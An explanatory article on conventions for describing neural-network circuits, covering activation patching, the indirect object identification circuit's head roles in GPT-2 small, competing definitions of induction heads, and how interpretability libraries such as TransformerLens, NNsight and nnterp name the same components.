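# Common formats for describing circuits and features in neural networks

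## What a circuit description contains and why groups need to share it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce the behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. When researchers trace a behaviour to a limited set of parts and the paths between them, they call the result a circuit. A circuit description is a record of that claim with enough detail for another group to test it by rerunning the experiments on the same network.

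In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues set out a research programme for studying circuits. Researchers have since published circuits for tasks as different as comparing two numbers and working out who received a gift, but they have not settled on a standard way to write circuits down.

### The parts that circuits refer to

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: each layer's attention module reads the vector and adds its output to it, then the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) does the same. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer computes

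state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", for example, the residual stream at the last position starts as a vector for the word "to" and ends as one from which the model predicts "Mary". The sum is what makes circuits practical to study. Each component contributes its own term, and a researcher can replace that term while leaving the others alone.

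Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value vector the head adds to the residual stream. A simple example is the previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the next position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 144 heads.

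An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. For example, an MLP layer might retrieve facts about Paris when the prompt mentions the city. A neuron is one unit of the hidden layer. One neuron might be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere.

Few neurons are that tidy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, a term with competing definitions that here means units of meaning that need not match any one neuron. One example is a direction in the residual stream that researchers can strengthen or suppress to make a model refuse requests more or less often. To find many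 features at once, researchers train a dictionary, an auxiliary model that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large set. They have used sparse autoencoders, the most common kind, to find millions of features in language models. Transcoders, a related kind, approximate an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing a single activation.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. In the induction circuit, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C, a previous-token head records at the position of C that the preceding token was B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and copies C. Some circuits cover a whole dataset of such prompts and others cover a single prompt, which matters when two groups compare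 results.

### Activation patching, ablation and faithfulness

The Mary and John sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which Wang and colleagues published a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), calls IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field. The task illustrates how researchers decide that a component belongs in a circuit. Their basic experiment is activation patching, which works as follows (the scores are invented for illustration).

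1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the scores, or logits, that it assigns to the two names as the next word. Suppose "Mary" comes out 3 points ahead of "John".
2. Run a counterfactual input that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John", and "Mary" trails by 3 points. Save the activation of every component.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the counterfactual run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.
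4. Measure the difference between the two names again. If Mary's lead has shrunk from 3 points to 1, this one swap has covered 2 of the 6 points that separate the two runs.

Repeating the swap for every head ranks the heads by effect. To test an edge, the researcher changes what one component passes to a particular later component and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that groups often estimate these effects from gradients instead of running each swap, because networks have so many edges.

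The experiment also runs in the other direction. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes patching an activation from the original prompt into the counterfactual run and measuring how much of the original answer comes back. Both procedures are called activation patching, but a head can pass one test and fail the other. The first tests whether damaging the head harms the answer while the rest of the network is intact, and the second tests whether restoring the head repairs the answer while the rest is still damaged.

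Ablation is the broader term for replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value: zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different input. Mueller and colleagues favour values from a counterfactual input because the component then takes only values it would actually reach.

Researchers also usually use ablation to test a whole circuit. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. On the example sentence, a fully faithful circuit would favour "Mary" over "John" by as much as the full model does. Researchers use this measure with different aims. Mueller and colleagues point out that some look only for the parts that help the model answer correctly, while others want every part that affects the answer, including parts that push towards the wrong name, "John".

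### Six things to specify

The checklist below covers what a second group needs to repeat such an experiment. It combines requirements from across the literature, and no standards body has issued it.

1. The exact model, meaning the checkpoint (the particular saved set of weights) and the tokenizer that splits the text. "A circuit in GPT-2" leaves readers to guess among several sizes, and a head number taken from one size picks out an unrelated head in another, or none at all. The tokenizer matters because the IOI measurement compares the scores of two single tokens. If a name splits into two pieces, there is no longer one score to compare, which is why Mueller and colleagues made sure that every name was a single token in every model they tested.

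2. The behaviour, with its prompts and their counterfactuals. Suppose the authors publish only the original sentences, and a second group builds its own counterfactuals by putting in a random name. That group is now studying how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which Mueller and colleagues treat as a different task from producing the right name. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, make a similar point about IOI: swapping the names and altering the sentence template can make different heads look necessary. If the second group then finds different heads, it cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong.

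3. The units. "Layer 5, number 12" might be a head, a neuron or a dictionary entry, and the count might start from zero or from one. Software adds to the confusion. According to *nnterp* (2025), which presents a uniform interface to transformers, each architecture in the widely used Hugging Face library follows its own naming conventions. For features the authors have to supply the dictionary itself, since, as Lan and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can produce different features. Feature 4,071 of an unpublished dictionary is a number that nobody else can look up.

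4. The connections, and the rule by which the authors kept some and dropped others. Take a circuit of two heads. The earlier head might feed the later one, or both might act on the output separately. With only the names of the heads, a second group can check that the pair matters, but it has no route to test. The gap between the two kinds of record can be wide. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary and a sparse version of the same transformer, trained to predict steps in formal proofs, and found that the sets of heads overlapped far more than the groups of connections did. Even the overlap in heads fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

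5. The test, which means the metric, the kind of ablation, the direction of patching and the code that ran it. A claim of "85 per cent faithfulness" with no ablation named is uncheckable, because zeroing the other components and averaging them can give different percentages for the same circuit. Seth and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which a change of ablation reversed the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. The metric can do as much damage. Lan and colleagues imagine auditors checking a circuit that flags urgent medical cases: several components that looked important when the study measured the probability of the "urgent" label had little or no effect, or the opposite one, on the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent". The case is hypothetical, but it shows why a second group has to know which quantity the first one measured.

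6. The labels, the short texts that say what each node represents or does, with the evidence for them. If the authors publish head numbers and effects alone, another group can confirm that ablating head 7 hurts the answer. It cannot check that head 7 copies the recipient's name, because nobody has written that claim down. A label without evidence is not much better. Lan and colleagues cite a study in which automated labelling produced plausible descriptions for features of networks with random, untrained weights.

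A second group can often work out a missing numbering convention by trial and error in a few days, but it cannot recover a lost dictionary or an unpublished set of counterfactual prompts. Any replacement it makes for these changes the experiment.

### The complaint about fragmentation

Researchers who build tools for circuit work report that results and methods from different papers are hard to combine or compare. Seth and colleagues, who built the CircuitKIT library, write that methods for finding, testing and using circuits come in "separate per-paper repositories with incompatible artifact formats". Anyone who wants to apply one paper's test to another paper's circuit therefore has to write conversion code for each pair. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) propose a record format called Manifestation Units in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They object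 that selectivity tables, circuit diagrams and feature lists "remain locked in per-study notebooks", where other people can't query or combine them. Mueller and colleagues object that new methods are often compared with old ones through "ad hoc evaluations", using metrics whose results may not generalise.

Each of these groups was introducing its own remedy (a library, a record format and a benchmark), so each had a reason to make the gap look wide. Lan and colleagues recount a case that provides better evidence. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 published contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that each account was partly right and that the two could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. A full record of what each group had tested, and how,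 might have exposed the mismatch sooner, though a shared file format alone would not have settled the dispute.

The same problem affects the methods that supply a circuit's units. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of interpretability methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, which supply the nodes for many feature circuits, fail on reproducibility. The paper's grades are judgements rather than measurements, and they do not cover circuit discovery.

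### Whether an agreed standard exists

A search of arXiv preprints in October 2026 found several proposals for recording circuits in a common form, but no format that the whole field has agreed on and none issued by a standards body. The search did not cover the standards bodies' own catalogues, so it could have missed an official document not mentioned in the research literature.

Two papers from 2026 are consistent with that result. Lan and colleagues state that no "widely accepted and consistently enforced approach" to auditing this kind of work exists yet, and Barez and colleagues still list established reporting practices among the field's needs. The two statements are not independent, since Lan, Oozeer and Barez co-wrote both papers.

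Lan and colleagues also sketch a common record in which every claim would use the same elements (nodes, edges, interventions and numerical outcomes) in a machine-readable form, so that a program could recompute the scores. Their precedent is MIAME, a 2001 convention in biology that lists the minimum information researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues offer these ideas as examples for debate, not as a finished specification, and Barez and colleagues describe the discussion so far as largely conceptual.

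The main objection to a standard, which Lan and colleagues discuss, is that the field is too young and early rules would restrict its methods. They answer that the rules should be minimal and open to revision. How well this answers the objection depends on what the standard requires. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads and layers, and that current ways of dividing them lack solid theoretical foundations. A standard that required everyone to use heads, or features from one kind of dictionary, would therefore settle a choice that researchers have good reason to keep open. The objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires researchers to state which units they used and publish what others need to locate them.

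## Naming attention heads by role: the indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed circuit description that other groups widely reused, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced how GPT-2 small completes indirect object identification (IOI) sentences and sorted the 26 attention heads involved into seven classes, each named for its role. At the time, Neel Nanda called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*.

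### The seven classes

Each head's address is its layer followed by its number within that layer, both counting from zero. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the addresses run from 0.0 to 11.11, and 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. Other papers write the same head as L9H6 or (9, 6).

The example sentence in the table is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Wang and colleagues call John the subject, or S, which is where the "S" in "S-inhibition" comes from.

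| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
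| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Takes over when the name movers are ablated |

The circuit works by elimination: it finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and outputs the other one.

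1. At "went", head 4.11 attends one word back and records that the word was "John".
2. At the second "John", head 5.5 finds that record and attends to "went". Head 3.0 attends to the first "John" directly. Both leave a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and write it into the final position, where it changes the name movers' queries.
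4. The name movers now attend mainly to "Mary" and raise her score.

The signal in step 3 has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its earlier position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one or both parts were wrong, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The lead of "Mary" over "John" came out at roughly

lead = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

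where each term is 1 if that part of the signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and identity is 0 if the name is random. With both intact the formula gives 3.30, against a measured 3.55. Inverting the position alone gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99, so the model now prefers "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore steer the name movers away from a place in the sentence more than from a particular name, a detail that the class name leaves out.

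### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the classes by working backwards from the output with path patching, a technique they introduced. In ordinary activation patching, a change to head 7.3 spreads through every later layer, so the experimenter can't tell whether 7.3 acts on the output itself or through another head. Path patching isolates one route. To test the route from 7.3 to the query of name mover 9.9:

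1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave an apple to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original again with 7.3 set to its value from the three-name version and every other head held at its original value. The MLP layers recompute. Save the query that 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original once more, changing only that query, and measure how far Mary's lead falls.

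The published figures are averages over more than 200 sentence pairs. Patching the direct paths to the output identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which push the output toward "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10, which push it away from "Mary". Patching paths into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching paths into the S-inhibition heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys then identified heads 2.2 and 4.11.

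Path patching shows that a head matters on a route, but the names also describe what the head does there. The evidence for the name movers is good. When Wang and colleagues passed a name directly through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The shared name fits the backup name movers less well, because it describes what they did after an ablation, and they do it in different ways. Ablating all three name movers cut Mary's lead by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues kept eight of these heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Among the others, head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

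### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole against three criteria. F(C) is the average lead of the right name when only the heads in circuit C run normally and every other head takes its average value over three-name sentences. F(M), the average lead in the full model, is 3.56.

- Faithfulness asks for a small gap between F(M) and F(C). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the lead.
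- Completeness asks that the two stay close when the same set of heads K is removed from both, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K. This catches missing duplicates. If a model has two identical routes and the circuit lists one, removing that route stops the circuit but not the model.
- Minimality asks that each head make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone.

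The circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the difference was as little as 1 per cent of the original lead. It passed the completeness test when K was a random set or a whole class, but failed when a search algorithm chose K to maximise the gap. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly the entire lead.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. By their list it has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would choose it, even though removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

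The list of heads contains no MLP layers, but the MLPs stayed active in all the tests, and ablating every MLP after the first layer turned the lead into a deficit of 1.1. The list also depends on the version of the paper. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference website gives 28 heads instead of 26, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which cites the 2023 version, lists head 2.9 as a third previous token head.

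### The same heads in a second task

A list of roles is of little use beyond the paper that introduced it unless circuits for other tasks share those roles. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small did badly on the task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium and first reproduced the IOI circuit there.

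A comparison of the top 2 per cent of heads for IOI and Colored Objects found that 25 of 32, or 78 per cent, were shared. The total of 32 is consistent with counting every head that appears in either circuit: 25 in both, four only in IOI (three inhibition heads and a negative mover) and three only in Colored Objects. Those last three are "content gatherers", a name borrowed from Lieberum and colleagues, and they pass information about which object the question concerns to the mover heads. A circuit for choosing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components with IOI.

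Overlap alone is weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit harmed a different task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit, largely because the circuits contained the same MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues measured overlap in attention heads, so this result does not overturn theirs, but it makes their second experiment more important. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, and its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced those heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours. If the heads' names described their roles correctly, this would make the mover heads attend less to those colours. It did, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

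The study also uses the same name for heads that behave differently. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 is also called a negative name mover, but it lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model. Addresses can be inconsistent too, as the paper prints the third inhibition head as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.

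The two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL, although several of the IOI heads in XL still acted as movers on both tasks.

### The role names in newer models

Some work from 2025 and 2026 returns to GPT-2 small because the roles of its heads are already assigned. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a theory of ablation on the IOI heads, and Mueller and colleagues search the four S-inhibition heads for the position and identity signals. Because the circuit is so well known, an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 correctly names 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but lists 7.6, which is not in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head.

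Other papers apply these roles to new models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with three to four billion parameters learn invented labels from examples in the prompt. They found duplicate token heads and negative heads, which they renamed "brakes" because they suppress whichever label appeared last. The same roles recur in all three models, but different heads fill them. The groups are also much bigger. About ninety heads read the labels, compared with three name movers in GPT-2 small, and about twenty "writers" record which kind of sentence each label followed. Ablating six named writers did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so a short list of heads can't describe that role.

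A rule for finding heads transfers to other models better than a list of specific heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads" in Qwen2.5 models. The study looked for them in three other model families by selecting every head whose activity revealed the hidden context with more than 85 per cent accuracy, then ablating those heads. The Qwen2.5 results largely held in these models.

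Some newer architectures also make it harder to give a role to a single head. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranked heads by their contribution to IOI, and in Qwen2.5-7B the top five were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Groups of heads in this model share keys and values, so ablating one shared part disables the whole group. The ranking therefore does not show that 0.1 matters on its own.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues against role names altogether. It considers discrete types too crude because one head can do several things and the types don't show how heads are related. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) offers a more modest scheme with three roles. A head is facilitating if ablating it harms task performance, interfering if ablating it helps, and irrelevant if ablating it does neither. These labels are easier to check, but they don't show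 how a head produces its effect.

### Two definitions of "induction head"

"Induction head" is the most widely used role name, and researchers define it in two ways. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by behaviour. They admit that their earlier usage was "a bit vague". Their test uses a sequence of random tokens that appears twice, and a head qualifies if it does two things:

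- prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the current token last time
- copying, which means raising the score of the token it attends to.

A researcher scores prefix matching on a repeated 100-token sequence by averaging the attention from each token in the second copy to the token 99 places back, so a perfect head scores 1.

The other definition of "induction head" is structural. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for the whole induction circuit of at least two heads, in which a previous token head typically feeds the later head's keys. Olsson and colleagues use it only for the later head.

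A head can copy text without relying on a previous token head. Exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describe one design that uses a previous token head and another that manipulates position information instead. A head of the second kind could pass the behavioural test but not meet a definition that requires a previous token head.

The IOI circuit contains a similar mismatch between a head's score and its place in the circuit. Wang and colleagues labelled 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 as induction heads because of where they attend in IOI sentences and which later heads they feed. They called 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy", and only 5.5 and 6.9 passed their test on random tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* relabelled the heads of GPT-2 small using a top-ten ranking by score, which also kept 5.5 and 6.9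 but dropped the other two. The mismatch does not cleanly test the structural definition, because Wang and colleagues skipped the weight analysis that would have confirmed the link to previous token heads.

Even groups that use the behavioural definition apply it differently. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) drops the copying test, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy. About 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or some 30 of 1,024, then reach its prefix-matching threshold of 0.3. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps both tests and requires a head to be in the top 5 per cent on each. There is some support for dropping the copying test, since Wang and colleagues found that most of their name movers also copied on random text. But prefix matching alone also admits heads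 that attend to the right token and do nothing with it.

The role assigned to a head also depends partly on the choice of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles from attention patterns on its own task, and 77 to 87 per cent of heads kept the same label when the sample of prompts changed.

A correct label can also be misleading for a particular task. An induction head that copied in the usual way would promote "went" at the second "John". In the IOI circuit, the later heads instead use its output as a pointer to the first "John", which Wang and colleagues say differs from the function in the original description of induction heads.

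Papers that reuse a list of induction heads also adopt the definition used to make it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), for example, takes its heads in Llama-2-7B from work by Feucht and colleagues. Publishing a full ranking at least lets other researchers compare their own heads with it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, compared its heads with another group's ranking of "Gaze Heads". Of the 32 heads it had classed as gaze heads, 23 were in the published top 100, compared with about three expected by chance.

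### Glossaries

Several researchers have tried to standardize usage by writing down definitions. Neel Nanda aims to provide a "canonical source" for the field's concepts in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. His entry on induction circuits follows the structural definition, but he calls "circuit" itself a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". He defines a circuit as the part of a model that computes interpretable features from earlier ones, whereas Wang and colleagues build theirs from whole attention heads.

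Other glossaries each cover a single paper. Merullo and colleagues define six terms in an appendix and note that they use "circuit" more loosely than Olah and colleagues did in 2020. Gao and Gao include a table of 16 terms, most of them names for parts of their own circuit. The table describes what a brake head does, but the link to Wang's negative heads is in the paper's introduction, so a reader who consults only the table won't learn that the role already had a name.

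## Addressing the same component in different models and libraries

Other researchers can use the label "name mover" only if they can find the head it refers to. In a paper, "9.6 in GPT-2 small" is enough to identify the head, but code must use the full name that its software library gives the activation, and the main libraries name the same activation differently.

### One activation, five names

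In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the name of a component such as the attention output of layer 5 (the sixth layer, since the count starts from zero) depends on the model's architecture. Interpretability libraries add a set of names shared across architectures.

| Software | Model | Name of the attention output of layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | GPT-2 | output of `transformer.h.5.attn` |
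| Hugging Face Transformers | Llama | output of `model.layers.5.self_attn` |
| TransformerLens, before version 3 | either | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` |
| TransformerLens 3 | either | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` |
| nnterp | either | `attentions_output[5]` |

A script that uses a name containing `transformer.h` fails on a Llama model, which has no component called that. In TransformerLens names, "hook" refers to a point in the computation where a researcher's code can read or overwrite an activation.

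Even an official name can be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the reference page for the new names, lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention module's output and once as the residual stream after attention, which is that output plus everything already in the stream. Both vectors have the same shape, so checking the shape would not reveal a mix-up.

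All five names refer to the whole attention module, but the IOI circuit consists of individual heads. In GPT-2's original code, one operation computes the queries, keys and values of every head together. For GPT-2 small, it returns a row of 2,304 numbers per token. Counting from zero, head 6's query occupies positions 384 to 447, and its value vector occupies positions 1,920 to 1,983. TransformerLens splits the row by head, so users can select head 6 directly.

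### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally gave components uniform names by reimplementing the models. Developers converted each model's weights to fit the library's single transformer implementation, so interpretability code written once ran on every supported model. However, somebody had to adapt the implementation to each new architecture, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug. Support for new models fell behind. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) puts the number of supported model families at roughly two dozen when version 2 came out.

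NNsight takes the opposite approach (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). It leaves the model's code unchanged and wraps every module (a named block of code, such as an attention layer) so that users can read or change its inputs and outputs. It works on any network written in PyTorch, the programming library that most of this research uses, and each module keeps its original name.

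In one example, the user addresses `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` in Llama-3.1-8B and sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, so the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth".

NNsight turns such an experiment into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and the points where they read from the model and write back to it. Users can save the graph as a JSON text file or send it to NDIF, a shared service that runs experiments on models too large for many research groups. The experiment can therefore be moved between computers, but not between architectures. For example, a graph that refers to `model.layers[16]` won't work on GPT-2, which has no module at that path.

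The two strategies also differ in loading time. Llama-3.1-8B took about 21 seconds to load in TransformerLens and 6 in NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the gap to converting the weights into a standard format.

### The same name with different numbers

Before version 3, TransformerLens's conversion also rewrote a model's weights by default, in ways that changed its activations but not its predictions.

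One rewrite, called folding, concerns layer normalisation. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector to a standard form x̂, multiplies it by learned scales γ and adds learned shifts β. The next operation multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b:

W(γx̂ + β) + b = (Wγ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

TransformerLens stores the two bracketed terms on the right as the new weight and bias. The operation's output is the same, but its input activation is x̂ instead of γx̂ + β.

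A second rewrite is centring. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, so that average has no effect on later layers. TransformerLens removes it in advance from everything that writes to the residual stream. If the stream had only three coordinates and an attention module's output was (3, 1, 2), centring would change the output to (1, −1, 0) and reduce its length from 3.7 to 1.4. Two groups could therefore report different but correct figures for the size of the attention output of layer 5 in GPT-2 if only one of them used centring.

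A third rewrite can change the result of an ablation. Each head's value vectors in GPT-2 include a fixed bias. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, this bias contributes the same vector at every position, and TransformerLens moves that vector into a bias shared by the whole attention module. Setting a head's output to zero therefore removes the fixed vector in the original code but leaves it in place after the rewrite. Replacing the head's output with its average gives the same result either way, because the average in the original code includes the fixed vector. A report of a zero ablation is therefore incomplete unless it states how the weights were processed.

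Other differences are accidental. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes a test on Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of its "expert" modules. A small rounding difference can send the token to another expert, and the reimplemented model's output scores differed from the original's with a standard deviation of about 0.002. According to notes in the TransformerLens source code, two standard ways of computing attention give results that differ by about 0.001 even with identical weights, because they carry out the arithmetic in a different order. Differences of this size would not disturb the IOI result, where even the weakest heads moved the lead by about 0.04, but they could change the order of two nearly tied components in a ranking.

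Position numbers can also shift because TransformerLens, by default, puts a beginning-of-text token before the prompt, even for models trained without one. In the Mary and John sentence, the second "John" is token 9 without the extra token and token 10 with it. The extra token also changes the activations, since heads tend to attend to the first position when no other position is relevant.

### nnterp: common names on the original code

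Clément Dumas wrote nnterp to give modules uniform names without reimplementing the models. His November 2025 paper, *nnterp*, explains that NNsight runs the Hugging Face code and nnterp renames the modules. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The common names are close to Llama's, so for a Llama model nnterp does little more than shorten the path to the layers. The original names still work.

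Modules also return their results in different forms, which renaming does not fix. Some return an array of numbers, and others return a tuple, a short list with the array as its first item. Version 4.54 of Transformers switched the layers of Qwen and Llama models from tuples to arrays. Code that took the first item would then get only the first prompt in the batch, with no error message. Dumas writes that the switch caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. In nnterp, `layers_output[5]` gives the array in either case.

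When a user loads a model, nnterp runs four kinds of check:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Attention probabilities sum to 1, if the user has turned on access to them.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas reports that the checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. He describes them as sanity checks that don't formally guarantee correctness. Users can supply their own list of names for an unsupported model, and a list that swapped the attention and MLP modules would probably pass the checks if attention probabilities were turned off, because both modules return vectors of the same size and changing either one affects the output.

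The paper claims coverage of more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families in its abstract, but gives the number of families as 21 in a later passage. An appendix lists the 26 model classes that passed testing, and is the most useful of these sources because a reader can look up a particular class. Access to attention probabilities is unfinished for four of the 26 classes, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

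The main limit of nnterp's names for circuit research is that they cover layers, attention modules and MLP modules, but not queries, keys, values or MLP neurons. The project page for version 1.3.0 still lists access to queries, keys and values among features the developer would like to add. Wang and colleagues' path patching changes the query of a single head, so a group repeating it in nnterp would have to use the original names for that step.

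Attention probabilities have a common name, but reading them requires a slower way of computing attention. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also warns that a model may transform the probabilities again before using them, in which case the exposed values are not exactly the ones it used.

### Saving an intervention with pyvene

An address is easier to reuse if it comes with the change that the researchers made there. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a library in which the user writes an intervention as a short configuration instead of as code. Their first example has three fields:

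- layer: 0
- component: `mlp_output`
- intervention type: replace the activation with another value

Users can save the configuration with the model and publish both on a hub such as Hugging Face. As a demonstration, Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of code to reproduce an experiment by Meng and colleagues that located factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL.

The configuration is easier to read than an NNsight graph, but it records less of the experiment. In the example, the user supplies the prompt, the token position and the affected dimensions when running the model. The configuration can include a fixed replacement value, but a counterfactual prompt is also supplied at run time. Someone with only the configuration could locate the module and see what kind of change to make, but wouldn't know which prompts to use.

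Position numbers are also easy to get wrong. The paper describes position 3 as the third token of "The capital of Spain is" but as the fourth token of "The capital of Italy is". The fourth is correct because the library counts from zero.

### TransformerLens 3

On 17 April 2026, Jonah Larson, the primary maintainer of TransformerLens, announced that version 3 would wrap the Hugging Face code, as NNsight does, instead of relying mainly on reimplementing models. The new system, TransformerBridge, uses an adapter for each architecture to map the original modules to the common names. At launch it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, although support for Mamba and some other non-standard designs was still rough.

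In version 3, the new hook names end in `hook_in` or `hook_out` wherever possible, so the residual stream entering layer 0 is `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. The old hook names still work as aliases, but Larson lists them as candidates for removal in version 4. Short model names such as "gpt2" now trigger a warning to use the full identifier, "openai-community/gpt2".

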